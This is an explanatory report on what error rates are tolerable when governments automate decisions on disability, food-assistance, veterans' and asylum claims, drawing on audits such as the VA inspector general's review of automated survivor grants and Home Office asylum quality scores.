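# What error rates should be tolerated when AI systems decide citizens' claims

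## How claims are decided and where automation enters

Every year governments decide millions of claims for disability benefits, unemployment pay, help with food, or asylum. Deciding whether a claim meets the legal conditions is called adjudication. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) gives a figure of about 2.2 million a year for disability claims alone in the United States. Officials get some of these decisions wrong, refusing people who qualify and paying people who do not.

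Agencies have used computers to handle claims for decades. Sweden, for example, has run its general child allowance as a fully automated process since 1979 (Enqvist, 2023, *Striking the Balance*). Agencies now give software other kinds of tasks. Some use statistical models to sort claims, and a few have begun to use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, to read a case file and propose a result. Because these systems also make mistakes, a government that uses one has to decide how many mistakes it will accept, and of which kind. The answer depends largely on the stage of a claim at which the software is used.

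### One claim, from the form to the tribunal

Suppose a warehouse worker in England has such bad arthritis that she can no longer cook, wash or walk far without help. She can claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which goes towards the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. About 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it in April 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the benefit, and the stages and figures that follow come from its statistical release *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

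She registers her claim, and DWP sends her a form that asks how her disability affects her. Her answers are the first evidence in the case. If she does not return the form in time, DWP refuses the claim automatically, unless it has noted that she needs extra support. If she returns it, the claim normally goes to an assessment provider, a contractor whose health professionals judge how far her condition limits her. They may work from the papers or question her by telephone, by video or in person. Missing the appointment can also end the claim.

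A DWP official called a case manager then decides the claim, using the assessor's advice and any other evidence. PIP has a daily living part and a mobility part, and the case manager can set each at nil, the standard rate or the enhanced rate. Only one of the nine possible results, nil for both parts, is an outright refusal. In April 2026 the median new claim took 18 weeks from registration to decision.

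If she disagrees with the result, she must first ask DWP to look at it again. This step, called mandatory reconsideration, took a median of 43 days in April 2026. She can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP may still change the decision in her favour before the hearing. If it does not, the tribunal upholds or overturns the decision.

Most claims never get that far. Of every 100 first decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, 54 gave an award. About 20 led to a request for reconsideration and 7 to an appeal, and a tribunal had overturned 3 by March 2026. (Some appeals were still open, so the last two figures may rise.)

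Those counts leave out everyone whose claim ended before an assessment. Over the five years to April 2026, roughly one new claim in six ended this way, because DWP refused it early, the claimant missed the appointment, or the claimant withdrew. The figures that follow claims through to the tribunal therefore omit refusals for late forms, the only clearly automatic refusals in this process. DWP later reversed some of these refusals. In July 2021 the share of reconsiderations that changed an award jumped, which DWP attributes mainly to claimants it had automatically refused after changing the time allowed for the form.

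The American process has similar stages but involves more bodies. A local office of the Social Security Administration checks matters such as age and work record. According to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determination Process*, a state agency then collects the medical evidence, arranges an examination if the records are insufficient, and makes the first decision. A different state team reconsiders a refusal. After that, the Social Security Administration explains, an administrative law judge hears the whole case afresh. Unlike the British tribunal, this judge is part of the agency, and the claimant can go to an outside court only after completing the agency's own appeal steps.

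Much of the work in deciding claims is handling evidence. One claimant's medical records can run to more than 1,000 pages, the National Academy of Social Insurance reports, while another claimant, with no health insurance or no fixed home, may bring almost nothing. Staff have not kept up, and the number of first claims waiting for a decision rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.2 million in July 2024, while the wait grew from 110 days to 231. Much of the appeal of automation is that it could shorten queues like this one, and delay itself harms people who turn out to qualify.

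### Asylum claims and demands for repayment

An asylum claim also goes from application to decision to appeal, but the evidence is different. Persecutors seldom document what they do, and people who flee often leave their papers behind, so the case may rest largely on the applicant's own account of the persecution she faces and on whether the official believes it. The official also has to judge a future danger, while a disability examiner mostly judges a present condition. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim can at least pay the arrears when it finds the mistake later, but a wrong asylum refusal can send someone home to face prison, torture or death.

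A claimant starts a new claim, but the agency starts the recovery of a past payment, sometimes years after the event, when the person has spent the money and may no longer have the payslips that would clear her. Ignoring a letter about a new claim leaves her with nothing, while ignoring a demand for repayment may leave her with a debt that the state can collect by force. The most notorious failures of automated welfare came largely from taking back money already paid out. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Michigan seized millions of dollars in wages and tax refunds after using an automated system to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts from averaged income figures, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for repayment.

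### Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

A wrongful refusal means denying, cutting or reclaiming something the person was entitled to. A wrongful grant means awarding something the person was not entitled to. In a hypothetical example, an office decides 1,000 claims, each with a plain yes or no. Of the claimants, 400 are actually entitled and 600 are not.

| Office A | Office grants | Office refuses |
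|---|---|---|
| Entitled (400 people) | 380 correct grants | 20 wrongful refusals |
| Not entitled (600 people) | 80 wrongful grants | 520 correct refusals |

Office A gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right, so its accuracy is 90%. A stricter Office B, deciding the same claims, wrongly refuses 80 of the 400 good ones and wrongly grants 20 of the 600 bad ones. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it turns away four times as many eligible people as Office A.

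| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of all claims | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful refusals, out of all claims | 2% | 8% |
| Wrongful refusals, out of all entitled people | 5% | 20% |
| Wrongful refusals, out of all refusals | 4% | 12% |

The last three rows matter almost as much as the first, because they show how the error rate depends on the denominator. Office B's 80 mistakes are 8% of all claims, 20% of claims from entitled people and 12% of refusals. All three figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A finance ministry may be satisfied with the 8%, while an entitled person who wants to know her chance of being turned away needs the 20%, and someone who has been refused needs the 12% to judge how likely the refusal is to be wrong.

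Accuracy is most misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 50 of the 1,000 claimants were entitled, an office that refused everyone would be 95% accurate, but it would have wrongly refused all 50 who were entitled.

Some programmes already measure the two kinds of error separately. Ho and colleagues explain that in the American food-assistance programme, the federal government tracks payment errors, meaning benefits that are too high or too low, separately from improper denials. A state could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

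The table simplifies real claims in two ways. First, an award can be too small. If the warehouse worker gets the standard rate when the law gives her the enhanced one, that is a partial wrongful refusal, although she will appear in the statistics as a successful claimant. Second, the office doesn't know in advance which 400 people are truly entitled. Reviewers have to work that out afterwards, and they can disagree about what counts as an error.

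### Four uses of automation

The phrase "AI deciding benefits" covers at least four practices, and an agency may use several of them on the same claim.

- Fixed rules that decide: programmers turn the legal conditions into if-then steps, and the computer issues the decision, as happens with about 99% of cases under Sweden's dental care subsidy, according to Enqvist.
- Risk scores that choose whom to investigate: a statistical model, usually built from past cases, ranks claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent or mistaken, and staff look into the ones at the top.
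- Decision support: software gathers, summarises or recommends while an official formally decides, as with a DWP tool that matches the illness a claimant enters to the closest entry on a central list, which the Big Issue has reported on.
- Language models that propose a result: the model reads the file, or the transcript of an appeal hearing, and drafts a recommendation for an official to accept or reject.

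The last of these is strictly a form of decision support, but it belongs in its own category because the official starts from a finished answer. An official who reads a summary of the medical notes still has to reach a conclusion, while one who reads a proposed refusal with reasons attached only has to agree, and may have a long queue of claims waiting.

Which use of automation is possible depends a good deal on how the law words its conditions. Under American disability law, officials assess an adult's claim by answering five questions in order, as they explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). The first is whether the person is doing substantial paid work, which in 2026 means earning $1,690 a month or more for claimants who are not blind. A computer with good payroll data could largely answer this. The second is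 whether the person has a severe medical impairment that has lasted or is expected to last at least a year, or is expected to end in death. The third is whether the impairment meets the standard of an official list of conditions serious enough to qualify on their own. The fourth is whether the person could still do her past work, and the fifth is whether she could adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience. No simple if-then rule can answer the fifth question. Enqvist reports that the Swedish agency automated its sickness benefit process only in part for the same reason, since judging a claimant's capacity for work required a detailed individual assessment.

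Fixed rules and learned models also fail in different ways. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, so one wrong figure in a claimant's record can lead to a wrong decision, and a badly written rule will produce wrong decisions on every claim it applies to. A learned model relies on patterns in past cases. Enqvist notes that it may be unaffected by a single wrong figure, but it can also reproduce any bias in those cases.

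The errors a system can make also depend on which decisions it can give. The deadline for the PIP form can only produce refusals. Officials use the American list of serious conditions to grant claims, and they never refuse someone merely for failing to match it. Learned models can be limited in the same way. Ho and colleagues describe one that Wisconsin used on stalled unemployment claims, which could either clear a claim for payment or leave it for staff. Such a model can add wrongful grants and leave entitled people waiting, but it cannot by itself refuse anyone. The harm from a wrong score likewise depends on what the score is used for. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists a model that picks out claims very likely to succeed so that staff can handle them sooner. Someone this model misses waits in the ordinary queue, while someone wrongly picked out by a fraud score may face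 an investigation or lose her payments while it lasts.

British law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since the Social Security Act 1998, but it presumes that humans are responsible for how the computers operate, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. In January 2026 a minister, Andrew Western, said in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions makes some decisions automatically but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). His answer does not rule out using AI to support decisions made by people, and the late-form refusal can be automated without AI.

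### What an error limit has to contain

An error limit is the highest error rate that a rule, target or argument permits. A requirement that "the system must be 95% accurate" would not have constrained the office that refused everybody, so a limit must first specify a type of error and the group of people over which its rate is calculated.

Setting a tolerable error rate also requires a way to measure errors. Counting successful appeals is easy, but it misses mistakes that nobody challenged. Having experts decide a random sample of claims again would include people who gave up without appealing, but it would lead to arguments over whether the experts are right.

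The system's error rate must also be compared with that of human officials. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that automated tools are imperfect and that administrators should ask whether they do better than humans at specific tasks. Ho and colleagues want agencies to have clear benchmarks for whether a human or an automated system poses the greater "risk of erroneous deprivation", a phrase from the test that American courts use to judge whether a procedure is fair. Both arguments require a human baseline, meaning the error rate of officials deciding the same kind of case without the system, which agencies often lack. Even with a baseline, matching it may not be good enough, since officials may be doing badly.

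The remaining part is a remedy, which has to cover both the person and the system. Suppose DWP were allowed to wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the people entitled to PIP, as measured by a yearly sample, and no more than its officials would wrongly refuse without the tool. If the sample showed 9%, someone would have to be obliged to switch the tool off, decide the refused claims again and pay what was owed. Without that obligation, DWP would not be bound by the 5% limit, and the warehouse worker would have to find the mistake herself and take it to a tribunal.

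## What counts as an error

If DWP had to keep wrongful refusals of PIP below 5%, its reviewers would need a rule for what to record as an error. Suppose the case manager had set the right rate for the warehouse worker but sent her a letter without reasons. Some agencies would count that decision as wrong and others as right, and the choice can move an error rate from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

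### Outcome, payment and procedure

An outcome error is a decision that reaches the wrong result or the wrong amount. A procedural error is a defect in how the office gathered the evidence, gave its reasons or notified the claimant, and it can occur even when the result is right. The official American definition of a payment error includes some errors of both kinds, although the term sounds as if it means only an outcome error measured in money.

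The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the US president's budget office, tells federal agencies to call a payment proper if the right person received the right amount, improper if not, and unknown if they cannot tell (OMB 2021). A payment is "technically improper" if the person and amount were right but the agency broke a statute or regulation in making it, for example by paying before it had all the evidence a regulation requires. Breaking a purely internal rule does not count. Agencies apply these labels to payments they have made, so a claim refused outright gets none. Older OMB guidance explicitly counted inappropriate denials as underpayments.

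Decisions in SNAP, the US food assistance program, can have two error rates, depending on whether procedural faults count. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5% of the cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits in fiscal year 2023 contained an error, while the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17%. Most of the other faulty cases had the right outcome but a procedural fault, such as a late, unclear or incomplete notice. Treating 44.5% as the share of households wrongly denied benefits would overstate that share more than twofold.

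SNAP's payment error rate covers only households that received benefits, and it ignores small mistakes (the tolerance in 2024 was $56). Utah's rate in 2024 was 5.74%, about half the national figure (USDA, 2025). Yet 67% of its refusals, terminations and suspensions had a case or procedural error, the second-highest share in the country, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

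### 8,100 automated grants to veterans' families

The gap was even wider in a set of automated decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans who died from a service-related illness or injury. Since 2020 the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which runs the department's benefits, has used software to decide some of these claims. The software takes data from scanned documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software can issue the decision, payment and letter without anyone looking at the case.

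The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, checked the results in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026). The inspectors started from 8,488 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. They randomly selected 80 of the 1,003 in which the cause of death was hypertension, and 80 of the other 7,485. They oversampled hypertension cases because early testing had suggested a higher risk of mistakes there. To keep the extra cases from distorting the total, they weighted the results so that each sampled hypertension case stood for about 13 decisions and each of the others for about 94. After removing cases outside the review's scope, they estimated the total at about 8,100 grants.

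| Fault | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 or so |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation the manual required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

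These faults vary greatly in importance. Most decisions cited only the death certificate, so a widow could not tell whether anyone had considered her other documents. Findings in the claimant's favour, such as a link between the death and military service, bind officials who later handle the claim, so omitting them from the letter could hurt her in a future dispute. Listing conditions in the wrong order on an internal sheet matters much less.

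VBA staff told the inspectors that officials who decided claims by hand often skipped the required long explanation too. In March 2025, after hearing the inspectors' early findings, the department deleted the requirement from its manual. Omitting the explanation no longer counted as an error in later decisions, so a fault rate of almost 100% on that item disappeared with no change to the software.

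VA OIG concluded that the evidence supported most of the grants, even though at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. WHQR blurred this distinction in its headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). The faults were mostly in paperwork, and most of those families were getting money the evidence entitled them to.

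VA OIG reported that "at least 2 percent" of decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million, but both numbers are lower limits. The best single estimates are 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 124 to 713 decisions, or roughly 1.5% to 9%, because the sample included only nine wrong payments, some of which represented 94 decisions each. If the law had set a limit of 5%, this sample could not have shown whether the system met it.

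VA OIG's total of $2.7 million in wrong payments includes both overpayments and underpayments, although Nieberg (2026) and WHQR describe all of it as overpayments. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a veteran whose officially recognised disability was hypertension but who died of pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. The system treated the two as the same and approved payments totalling $22,692. In other cases it set the wrong start date, or failed to add the money that some surviving spouses should get for a caregiver.

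### VBA's objections and the weaker checklist

VBA staff agreed during the review that the decisions and letters left out evidence and favourable findings. In its formal reply, however, VBA said that the decisions met all legal requirements and promised changes only to comply with its own procedures. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and lets an agency put them in either the decision or the letter. But VA OIG found that in most cases they appeared in neither, which weakens that defence.

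VBA also objected to the sampling because VA OIG had not explained how it determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding and had sampled those claims more heavily only to test a suspicion. The weighting corrects any distortion in the totals. VBA's complaint was still reasonable, because VA OIG published no separate error rates for the two groups, and those rates would have helped VBA fix the rules.

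The two sides also disagreed about quality review, in which an agency re-examines a sample of its decisions against a checklist. For claims decided by hand, VBA's reviewers check whether the evidence summary is complete, whether staff gathered the evidence properly and whether the overall decision is appropriate. For automated claims, they mainly checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. They did not check the favourable findings, the list of evidence or the explanation, where nearly all the faults were.

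VBA defended the difference by saying that manual checklists exist to catch variation between people, which software does not have. That is true, but software that leaves an item out of one letter will leave it out of every letter like it, so even a small sample would have exposed the problem. An analyst at VBA had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, and VBA closed the report the same month without changing anything. The inspectors found similar errors when they looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. In July 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation for a stricter checklist but kept open its recommendation that VBA make the decisions and letters comply with the law.

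The review does not show whether the software did better or worse than people, because the inspectors sampled no claims that staff had decided by hand. The next section covers officials' accuracy.

### A system that could only say yes

All 160 sampled decisions were grants because the system could not refuse claims. If a claim failed any of the rules, the software passed it to staff, who could grant or refuse it. The software's rate of wrongful refusals was therefore zero by design, although it could still pay an entitled person too little. Nieberg notes that the investigators found no inaccurate denials, but a sample of only grants could not have contained any, so the review provides no evidence about how automated refusals would perform.

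The same agency also automated claims for burial costs, using software that could refuse them. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) covers about 12,500 of these claims. Congress had widened the right to repayment for transporting a veteran's body from January 2023, but VBA did not update the rules until August. In an estimated 4,000 claims, or 32%, the system refused transport costs to people who qualified and had sent the required evidence. VBA later found and paid these claims. VA OIG put the error rate at 83% counting every kind of fault, while 16% of claims ended in an underpayment. Those percentages apply only to claims from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, among which wrongful refusals are easier to find than wrongful grants.

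### Why there is no answer key

To mark a decision wrong, a reviewer has to know the right one. That is easy when an official has added up a claimant's earnings incorrectly. But many legal conditions are vague. Two competent examiners can read the same medical file and disagree about whether a 55-year-old with a bad back could adjust to other work, and there is no independent record of the correct answer to check them against.

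The facts can be uncertain too. VA OIG counted the pulmonary hypertension award as an error because linking that condition to the veteran's recognised one required a medical opinion, and the system paid without one. A doctor might have supported or rejected the link. The inspectors showed that the award lacked the necessary evidence, without having to show that the family had no right to the money.

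Even when the facts are clear, the rules can conflict. VBA refused to pay transport costs in about 900 of the burial claims, with about $476,000 at stake. In each, the claimant had ticked "no" when the form asked whether she was responsible for those costs, but had attached an itemised funeral bill showing that she was. One part of VBA's manual allowed staff to treat the bill as a claim for the costs, while another told them to refuse if the claimant had answered "no", so whether a refusal was an error depended on which part staff applied. Managers and staff gave the inspectors conflicting answers about what they would do. One manager would have paid because the bill showed that the claimant had incurred the costs, and added that the long forms can confuse people. In November 2024 VBA rejected the inspectors' view that the refusals were errors. A month later it told its offices that such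 a bill could count as a claim, but maintained that its earlier answer had been correct under the policy of the time.

Reviewers also make plain mistakes. VA OIG rechecked the work of VBA's local quality reviewers for *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) and found that the reviewers had missed errors in about 9,900 of 28,400 reviews, or 35%. At least 35% of the reviewed work therefore contained an error, whatever score the reviewers had given it. Staff whom a reviewer had faulted could ask for reconsideration, and in about half of those cases managers wrongly removed the error. VA OIG (2024) acknowledged that VBA had improved its quality reviews but still found deficiencies.

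An agency that reports its own accuracy may also have little incentive to find more errors. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft opinions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the programme had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won. The researchers concluded from internal records that this was probably deliberate, because correcting errors conflicted with meeting the board's "accuracy" target.

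Error rates are still meaningful, because reviewers can agree on many cases and put the rest in OMB's "unknown" category. But an agency that reports 4% wrong and 96% right has usually had to count some doubtful cases as right or wrong. It would be more honest to report disputed cases separately. If a hypothetical agency reported 4% wrong, 88% right and 8% disputed, it would be much harder to declare that it had met a 5% limit.

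### A right result with no usable reasons

Suppose an office correctly refuses a claim but sends a letter that does not explain why. This is not an outcome error, and the claimant loses no money she was due, but she has no way to find out whether the refusal was right. If the office sends the same kind of letter to people it has wrongly refused, some of them will give up, and their cases will never be recorded as errors.

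Claire Hillan Sosa, a lawyer who represents disabled veterans, told WHQR that when a refusal letter leaves out something the law requires, the decision is not final and the claim is still pending. On that view, the claim remains open even if the refusal was correct.

When an agency breaks a payment rule, OMB asks it to consider whether the rule was needed to get the right amount to the right person. That test suits a rule about the order of items on an internal sheet, but it is a poor test for a rule that requires reasons, because claimants usually receive the reasons after the office has set the amount and use them to check it. A letter without usable reasons should therefore count as a serious procedural error but stay out of the outcome error rate, where it would make correct payments look incorrect.

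### A refusal that was right on the file

A British immigration case is harder to classify. To extend his visa, Mr Mandalia had to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 days in a row. His bank statements covered only 22 of those days (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2015), and the UK Border Agency refused him without asking for the missing statements. The refusal was correct on the documents the caseworker had.

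According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the government argued that its instructions did not oblige staff to tell Mandalia about the gap in his bank statements before refusing his application. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and unanimously quashed the refusal. The instructions told caseworkers to request evidence when they were unsure whether it existed, and gave bank statements missing from a series as an example.

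Failing to ask was a procedural error. Whether there was also an outcome error depends on the missing statement. If it showed at least £5,400 on all six days, the agency refused someone who qualified. If it showed less, the agency reached the right result by an unlawful route. A reviewer with only the original file cannot tell which, and a careless one would mark the refusal as correct. VBA's quality reviewers would record the failure to ask as a "benefit-entitlement error". According to VA OIG's *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020), they use that category when an official breaks the rules in a way that affects or could affect the outcome.

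This matters a great deal for software, which can only work from the record it receives. If testers compare its decisions with the same incomplete record, a system that never requests missing evidence could get a perfect score while refusing people who qualify. The burial system had a similar problem even when the document was in the file. It could not read funeral bills, and in about 1,300 such claims nobody paid the transport costs.

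Reviewers should judge outcome errors against the evidence the office ought to have gathered and read. This makes quality review slower and more expensive, because reviewers have to write to some claimants in the sample to ask for missing evidence. Some claimants will not reply, and reviewers should record their cases as unknown.

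## How often officials get claims wrong

In the year to October 2025, staff at the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, reviewed 3,040 decisions from its main adult casework units. They put 6% in the worst category, for decisions that were probably wrong or that mishandled matters such as safeguarding. They also found that 24% contained at least one error serious enough to cast doubt on the result, and they rated 46% unsatisfactory. Any of these figures could be taken as the human error rate in asylum claims, and the choice would determine whether a machine that got 15% of claims wrong looked much better or much worse than the officials.

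### Three error rates from one sample

The counts come from *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The inspectors took the scores from the Home Office's own quality reviews, in which officials mark their colleagues' decisions. The Home Office aims to review 2% of decisions this way. Reviewers class each error as minor, significant or "fail", then score the decision from 1 to 5.

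| Score | What the reviewer found | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% minor errors | 1,174 | 39% |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors | 456 | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 687 | 23% |
| 4 | At least one fail error, but the result is "probably correct" | 537 | 18% |
| 5 | At least one fail error, and either the result is "probably wrong" or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding, security or modern slavery | 186 | 6% |

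The Home Office treats scores 1 and 2 as satisfactory. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission in how the official considered the claim. A fail error affects the decision so much that the result "cannot necessarily be relied upon". A reviewer who gives a score of 4 therefore does not fully trust the result but guesses that it is right. If one in five of those guesses were wrong, about 107 more decisions would have had the wrong result, raising the share of wrong results to nearly 10%. But some decisions with a score of 5 may have reached the right result and failed only on a special policy.

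Chance explains little of this uncertainty. If the Home Office picks its cases at random, a sample of 3,040 gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point on a rate of 6%, far smaller than the margin for the sample of 160 automated veterans' claims. But the inspectors and the Home Office disagreed on how to count the scores. For the same 12 months, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, while the inspectors calculated 54%, and they could not reconcile the two figures.

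The scores also combine grants and refusals, so nobody can use them to work out how often the Home Office refuses people who qualify for protection. This gap matters more for setting an error limit than the previous one.

### How 54% satisfactory became 94% correct

Until recently the Home Office published a single figure each year for the share of sampled decisions that met its standard. It was 52% in 2023/24, down from 72% a year earlier. The inspectors' count for 2023/24 was 45% of 998 decisions, but they left out several teams, including those that handle unaccompanied children and people in detention. Some of the drop from 72% to 52% may come from a change in how decisions were marked. According to an immigration newsletter, *A quick one from me on the stats*, the Home Office changed how it measured quality in October 2022, halfway through the earlier year.

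Scores were also higher between July 2019 and December 2020. The chief inspector found that the Home Office met its target of 75% satisfactory decisions in some quarters of that period and narrowly missed it in others. A human baseline can evidently move by 20 percentage points or more within a few years, so a tool tested against the officials of 2023/24 would have a much lower standard to meet than one tested against the officials of 2020.

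The figure for 2024/25 came out late. A Home Office minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament in February 2026 that the department was reviewing its "methodology and thresholds" to be more transparent. When the Home Office resumed publication soon afterwards, it gave all five scores, which is an improvement, but it also labelled scores 1 to 4 as "correct". Under the old definition, 54% of the decisions in the inspectors' table were satisfactory, while 94% of the same decisions were correct under the new one. The chief inspector had warned that this plan risked increasing the number of low-quality decisions described as correct.

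The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) that 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 had significant or fail errors. This corresponds to scores 3, 4 and 5 combined, so it is comparable with the inspectors' 46% (or the 38% implied by the Home Office's count), not the 6%.

### Reasons to doubt the 6%

In August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team reviewed a sample of 47 out of 348 grants and found that 37 of the 47, or 79%, had too little evidence to support a decision. These grants should count as unknown, because an applicant with a thin file may be a genuine refugee whom the interviewer failed to question properly. The chief inspector goes too far in describing the grants as likely to be incorrect. The sample was also small, and the inspectors do not explain how the team chose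 it. Still, routine reviewers found only 6% of decisions probably wrong or in breach of a special policy, and it is hard to believe that they applied the same standard to the evidence.

The routine reviews appear to be weak. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of technical specialists, who support decision makers and give them feedback. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of 258 such checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score, and some units did no checks. Another Home Office team rated the units' quality controls as "limited" in July 2025 and later raised this to "moderate", without taking the quality scores into account. Outside the asylum system, local reviewers at the US veterans' agency also missed errors in about a third of the reviews that the agency's watchdog rechecked.

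*A quick one from me on the stats* calls the 6% "unrealistically generous" because tribunals overturn a much larger share of the refusals they hear. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because tribunals hear only refusals that someone has challenged, sometimes with evidence the first official never had. The 37 thin files are better grounds for doubting the 6%, since they come from the Home Office's own check of first decisions.

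It seems reasonable to treat 6% as a rough lower estimate of the rate of wrong results in British asylum decisions, though the true rate could be well above that. The 46% figure is not an estimate of wrong results, because it includes many decisions that were badly reasoned but still right.

### How American disability reviews pick their cases

The US Social Security Administration made about 2.36 million first decisions on disability claims in fiscal year 2025. A 1% error rate would mean about 23,600 wrong decisions. The agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* has no performance measure for the accuracy of these decisions. It does have one for speed, and the agency wants to cut the average wait from 226 days in 2025 to 140 in 2027.

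The accuracy rates in that document concern overpayments. In fiscal year 2024 the rate was 98.72% for Disability Insurance, which covers disabled workers, and 89.97% for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports old, blind or disabled people with little income or savings. Like the payment error rates described earlier, these accuracy rates leave out wrongful refusals.

The agency does review disability decisions, but it selects many of the cases in a way that makes a simple error rate misleading. Its officials described three kinds of review to claimants' representatives in the Social Security Administration's *National Organization of Social Security Claimants Representative Conference* (2025):

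- Reviewers look again at half or more of certain allowances, meaning decisions in the claimant's favour, before they take effect.
- A statistical model picks out denials that are likely to contain errors. The officials said this answers the concern that the agency worries only about incorrect allowances.
- A separate quality review covers first decisions, reconsiderations, and later checks on people who already receive benefits.

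On 18 April 2025, about 5,900 allowances were waiting for review, compared with roughly 1,000 cases in each of the other two queues. These backlogs are not yearly totals, but they suggest the agency still spends more effort looking for wrongful grants than wrongful refusals.

Suppose a state office refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. The model flags 100 of the refusals for review, and 20 of those turn out to be wrong. The reviewers find an error rate of 20%, although the office's rate is 5%. If they correct the 20 mistakes before anyone receives a letter, the final rate falls to about 3%. The fair comparison for a decision tool is with the 5% if it replaces only the first official, and with the 3% if it replaces the review as well. A comparison with the 20% would favour the company selling the tool. To find the 5%, the agency has to review a random sample of refusals.

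The American food-assistance programme comes closer to measuring how often eligible people are refused. 17% of its refusals, terminations and suspensions are inaccurate. But an eligible person's risk of refusal also depends on how many households the state approves. If a state correctly approves 200 households and refuses 100, 17 of them wrongly, it has refused 17 of the 217 eligible households, or about 8%. If it approved fewer, the same 17% would mean a higher risk.

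Baselines also go out of date when an agency changes who decides. Since January 2025, experienced disability examiners in some states have been able to approve certain adults with physical conditions without a medical consultant's review. This could increase wrongful grants but should not increase wrongful refusals, because it applies only to decisions fully in the claimant's favour. An overall accuracy rate from 2024 would no longer describe the process a new tool would replace.

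### Why officials make mistakes

In the first nine months of 2023 the Home Office recruited more than 800 asylum decision makers to help clear its backlog. According to the chief inspector, it did not test candidates for the skills the job requires, and some could not analyse evidence or write a decision when they arrived. The National Audit Office agrees that some recruits were ill-suited to the work and that decisions suffered. Managers told its auditors that new staff took about seven months to become fully effective. The inspectors found that people who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months, so a typical leaver would have been fully effective for only about four months.

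Training did not make up for this. In the inspectors' summer 2025 survey of decision makers, 44% said they had received no mentoring. Turnover has since slowed. The inspectors calculated an annual rate of 42% for April 2024 to May 2025, while *Letter from the Acting Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (Ridley, 2026) gives a figure of 22% for December 2025.

Managers also raised productivity targets in July 2025, although none of the core units was meeting its quality target. Of the 252 decision makers who answered the survey, 84% said that senior managers put quantity first and 2% said quality. The unhappiest staff may have been the most likely to reply. EIN, an immigration law website, reports that the Home Office has accepted the chief inspector's recommendations, which include making quality a priority again alongside productivity.

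Time pressure in the main interview can lead to errors. In 2023 the Home Office limited the interview to two hours, later with an optional extension. About 77% of the survey's respondents disagreed that this was enough to explore a claim thoroughly, and the inspectors found cases in which officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours, and that interviews were averaging two hours and one minute. But the shorter interviews did not always save time. Between October 2024 and June 2025 almost 18% of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit.

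No one can say how many of the errors come from targets, because the Home Office changed its recruitment, training and interviews at around the same time. American evidence on staffing is even less direct. NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) summarises an inspector general's finding that state disability offices lost key technical staff between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. Output per worker fell by 21% and claims took longer, but neither shows that decisions became less accurate.

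Officials also make wrong decisions because the file is incomplete. *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026) reports that the UN refugee agency audited 60 British asylum interviews and found that the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end of 19 of them. The Home Office decided many of these cases without another interview. A language model reading the same 19 transcripts would lack the same information. The National Audit Office adds that, because of a shortage of legal advice, some issues that officials could have resolved in the first decision go to appeal.

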